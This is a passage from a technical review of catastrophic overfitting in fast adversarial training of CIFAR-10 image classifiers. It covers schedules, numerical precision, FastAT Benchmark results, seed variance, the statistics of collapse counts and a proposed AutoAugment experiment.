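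One known difference is the learning rate schedule. The 25 runs cut the rate at epochs 50 and 75, and the 2022 run cut it at epochs 100 and 105. But some of the 25 networks collapsed before epoch 50, when the rate was still the same as in the 2022 run, so the timing of the cuts cannot be the whole explanation.

Wong and colleagues warned that some schedules and training lengths make a collapse more likely. Their recipe used a cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate rises from zero to a peak and returns to zero within about 30 epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such a schedule can act as hidden early stopping, because training ends before the network has time to collapse. They offer this as one reason why their PGD-2 runs stayed robust at 8/255 when another group's had collapsed, although that group also used a different optimiser inside the attack.

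Rice and colleagues found something similar for robust overfitting. A 50-epoch run with random-start FGSM and a cyclic schedule ended with 46.8% robust accuracy, about as good as the best epoch of a 200-epoch run that cut the learning rate in steps. These comparisons change both the length of training and the shape of the schedule, so we can't tell from them which of the two matters.

This can mislead augmentation studies. If AutoAugment only slows learning, it could delay a collapse past the last epoch of a short run and appear to prevent it. AutoAugment could also wrongly appear to cause a collapse if its run is longer than the baseline's because harder images need more training.

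### Numerical precision

Many fast recipes use half precision for part of their arithmetic, storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32. Half precision cut the time Wong and colleagues needed for one-step training on ImageNet from 14.6 hours to 12.1.

The documented danger of half precision is in testing, where limited precision in the gradients can make a network look more robust than it is. For this reason, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained in half precision but always tested in single precision (32 bits). The smallest positive number in the usual half-precision format is about 0.00000006, so a gradient of 0.00000001 rounds to zero. Its sign is then also zero, and the attack does not change that pixel. In single precision, the same gradient would move the pixel by a full step.

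Numerical precision might also affect training, since Golgooni and colleagues blame collapse on pixels with tiny, unstable gradients. Rounding could flip the signs of some of these gradients, which might make collapse more likely. It could also set the smallest ones to zero, which is roughly what the ZeroGrad remedy does on purpose. This is speculation, because none of these papers compares collapse rates at the two precisions.

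### The FastAT Benchmark

One response to these differences is to run every method in the same code. Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark, published in April 2026, does this for more than twenty fast training methods. On CIFAR-10, every method trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and weight decay. The only augmentations are padded crops and horizontal flips, and extra images are forbidden.

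Each method runs with three seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so it determines the initial weights, the order of the images and the random crops. The table gives averages and standard deviations for six of the methods. ELLE adds a penalty to make the loss change more linearly around each image.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
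|---|---|---|---|
| ELLE | 77.78 ± 8.82% | 47.19 ± 8.82% | 32.46 ± 25.27% |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66 ± 4.65% | 48.27 ± 5.33% | 43.09 ± 5.33% |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17 ± 0.95% | 42.49 ± 0.27% | 37.28 ± 0.30% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 ± 2.34% | 53.07 ± 0.28% | 47.77 ± 0.41% |
| LIET | 80.68 ± 0.51% | 55.97 ± 0.19% | 49.99 ± 0.15% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 ± 0.32% | 54.17 ± 0.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% |

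ELLE's average accuracy under AutoAttack is probably not close to the accuracy of any of its three networks. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce this average and standard deviation. By the same arithmetic, the network at 3% would still have had about 37% accuracy under PGD-50, which would make it a case of gradient masking.

For random-start FGSM, two runs at 46% and one at 37% would fit. These are reconstructions, and other combinations are possible, but a spread of 5 or 25 points is a clear sign that the seed matters. Instability also depends on the dataset. NuAT was one of the most robust and consistent methods on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.41 ± 3.29%, and its clean accuracy varied by 14 points.

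Even in shared code, a single option can affect robustness more than the choice of method. PGD training scored 44.33% under AutoAttack without weight averaging and 50.49% with it. The benchmark holds augmentation fixed, so it provides no evidence about AutoAugment, but its code would be a good place to test AutoAugment's effect.

### How a final table can hide a collapse

Plain FGSM has one of the lowest standard deviations in the benchmark, at 0.30 points. But when Chao Pan retrained three networks with it under the same protocol for *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, all three collapsed around epoch 20.

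Checkpoint selection explains the difference. The code keeps the network with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, so it skips any network whose score has fallen to near zero. The averaged network tends to collapse later, so it can still provide good checkpoints. The published score therefore comes from a network saved before or around the collapse, and three such networks can easily resemble each other.

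Plain FGSM has the lowest clean accuracy of all the methods on CIFAR-10, at 69%, which suggests that selection may have kept networks from early in training. The early-stopped runs by Wong and colleagues had similarly low clean accuracy.

The logs are more informative than the results table, which covers 21 methods with three runs each. The logs contain the 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs that Pan examined, about one run in six, but only two methods in the table have a standard deviation above 2.2 points under AutoAttack.

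Selection can also fail in the opposite way, by picking a collapsed network, as happened in two of Pan's four runs without the reset rule. The four runs' AutoAttack scores average 29.1%, but each score is more than 20 points from that average. A study of collapse should therefore publish each run's scores at both the last epoch and the selected epoch, with and without weight averaging.

### What a spread measures

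A small standard deviation does not always mean that a method is reliable. Li, Liu and colleagues report standard deviations as low as 0.01 points, but they obtained them by testing the final network three times. These figures measure the randomness of the attack, not how much the results would vary if the network were trained again.

A method can also fail in the same way with every seed. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used "free" training on SVHN at 12/255, robust accuracy was 18.50 ± 0.00% over five seeds, because every network predicted the same class for every image.

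Wong and colleagues tested an older random-start recipe on handwritten digits with ten seeds and got a robust accuracy of 34.58 ± 36.06%. Their own version of the attack gave 86.21 ± 0.75%. With a spread that wide, someone who ran only one seed and got lucky could have reported the older recipe as a success.

### Why the same seed may not give the same run

Two runs with the same seed can still differ in their random events. In Pan's experiments, adding extra tests changed which seeds led to collapse. PGD begins at a random point, so each test can use up random numbers that would otherwise have gone to later crops, flips and attack starting points.

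AutoAugment creates the same difficulty because it uses random numbers to choose its operations. Turning it on with seed 1 can change the order of the images and the noise in the attack, as well as the images themselves. If a run with seed 1 collapses with AutoAugment but not without it, the cause may be the new sequence of random numbers rather than the altered images.

Using separate random number generators for the initial weights, image order, crops, policy, attack and tests would solve most of this problem. A dummy policy that draws all of AutoAugment's random numbers and then returns the image unchanged is another safeguard. If the dummy policy changes which seeds collapse but not how many, the code is working as it should.

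### How many runs are enough

No collapse in a handful of runs is weak evidence of safety. If each run collapses independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual one-sided 95% level, makes that chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For four runs, 0.05 to the power ¼ is 0.473, so p, the upper limit on the collapse rate, is about 53%. Pan gives this figure for the four CIFAR-10 runs with the reset rule, none of which collapsed. The limit is 63% for three runs without a collapse, the number in the benchmark, and 26% for ten. It takes 29 such runs to bring the limit below 10%.

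By the same reasoning, when all 25 runs collapse, the true collapse rate is at least 89%. The surviving 110-epoch run with random-start FGSM therefore probably differed from those 25 in more than its seed.

Comparing two recipes requires a different calculation, such as Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split the collapses at least as unevenly as observed. Suppose two of four runs collapse with AutoAugment and none of four without it. If the recipe makes no difference, the two collapses are equally likely to fall on any of the 28 possible pairs of runs. Six pairs lie entirely within the AutoAugment group and six entirely within the other group. The two-sided p-value is therefore 12/28, or 0.43, so a split this uneven would often occur by chance.

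For k collapses among n runs of one recipe and none among n runs of the other, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{2\binom{n}{k}}{\binom{2n}{k}}$$

| Runs per recipe | Collapses | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 against 0 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 3 against 0 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 4 against 0 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 5 against 0 | 0.03 |

The observed rates are 50% and zero in every row, and only the number of runs changes. With one run of each recipe, the p-value is 1 whatever the outcome. This applies to the comparison between the failed and successful DeiT-S runs, at least as published.

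Ten runs per recipe may still be too few. If one recipe truly collapses in 50% of runs and the other never does, there is only a 62% chance that five or more of the first recipe's ten runs will collapse. With 20 runs per recipe, that chance rises above 99%, and five collapses against none gives a p-value of 0.047.

Gradual effects take fewer runs to detect. If robust accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.18 points, which is small enough to detect a one-point loss. This calculation applies only to networks that stayed robust. Collapsed networks need to be counted separately, because including them in the average would make a rare collapse look like a small loss in every run.

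### A proposed experiment

This proposed design, which is not a published study, would test whether sudden collapse on CIFAR-10 is caused by AutoAugment itself, the attack, or the way training begins. All networks would be ResNet-18s trained at 8/255 in the benchmark's code, with 20 seeds per condition.

| Use of the AutoAugment policy | Random-start FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 runs | 20 runs |
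| On every image from the first batch | 20 runs | 20 runs |
| On a share of images that rises from 0 to 100% over ten epochs | 20 runs | 20 runs |

The gradual condition is modelled on the augmentation warm-up in the DeiT-S experiments. Runs without the policy have nothing to introduce suddenly or gradually, so both conditions can share one baseline per attack. Flips, crops and Cutout should be the same in all 120 runs, because papers differ on whether "AutoAugment" includes them.

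The one-step baseline needs to collapse in some runs but not all, so that the experiment can detect whether AutoAugment makes collapse less or more frequent. A pilot study could adjust the FGSM step size until about a quarter of the baseline runs collapse. If five of 20 baseline runs collapsed, the difference would be significant only if none of the 20 AutoAugment runs collapsed, or if at least 13 did.

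The researchers should define a collapse before they begin, for example by Pan's criterion. For each run, they should log clean, FGSM and PGD-10 accuracy at every epoch, for both the current and the averaged weights. They should test the last network and the selected one with AutoAttack in single precision. No run should stop early. Going by the benchmark's training times, the 120 runs would take about 150 GPU-hours, plus the time for AutoAttack.

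If the policy changes the number of collapses, a second stage could remove one operation at a time. The code should replace the removed operation with one that leaves the image unchanged, because deleting it from the list would make the other operations more frequent, as happened when Rebuffi and colleagues shortened RandAugment's list. A dozen independent removal tests at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so any promising result needs repeating with new seeds.

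In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually test a new augmentation together with classical ones such as flips, and at only one probability. When they tested five augmentation methods at ten probabilities, the newer methods improved robustness only in combination with classical augmentation, and the probability made a significant difference. Additional runs could therefore apply the policy to 25% or 50% of images throughout training, or leave out the flips and crops.

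The main results would have different meanings:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| More collapses with the policy under FGSM, however it is introduced, but none under PGD-10 | AutoAugment makes the one-step attack more likely to fail |
| More failures only when the policy starts at full strength | The start of training is the problem, and the logs would show whether the networks had ever been robust |
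| Failures with the policy under both attacks | A weak training attack is not the main cause, so the images may be too hard or the code may be faulty |
| Equal numbers of collapses, but slightly lower AutoAttack accuracy with the policy | AutoAugment has a steady cost and no detectable effect on collapse |
| Fewer collapses with the policy | AutoAugment protects one-step training, or delays the collapse, which longer runs could check |
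| High PGD-10 accuracy but low AutoAttack accuracy | The policy inflates the PGD score, at least in part |

Finding no difference would not rule out an effect of the policy. If five of 20 runs collapsed with the policy and five of 20 without it, the true collapse rates could still differ by about 27 percentage points in either direction. Halving that margin would take about 80 runs per condition.
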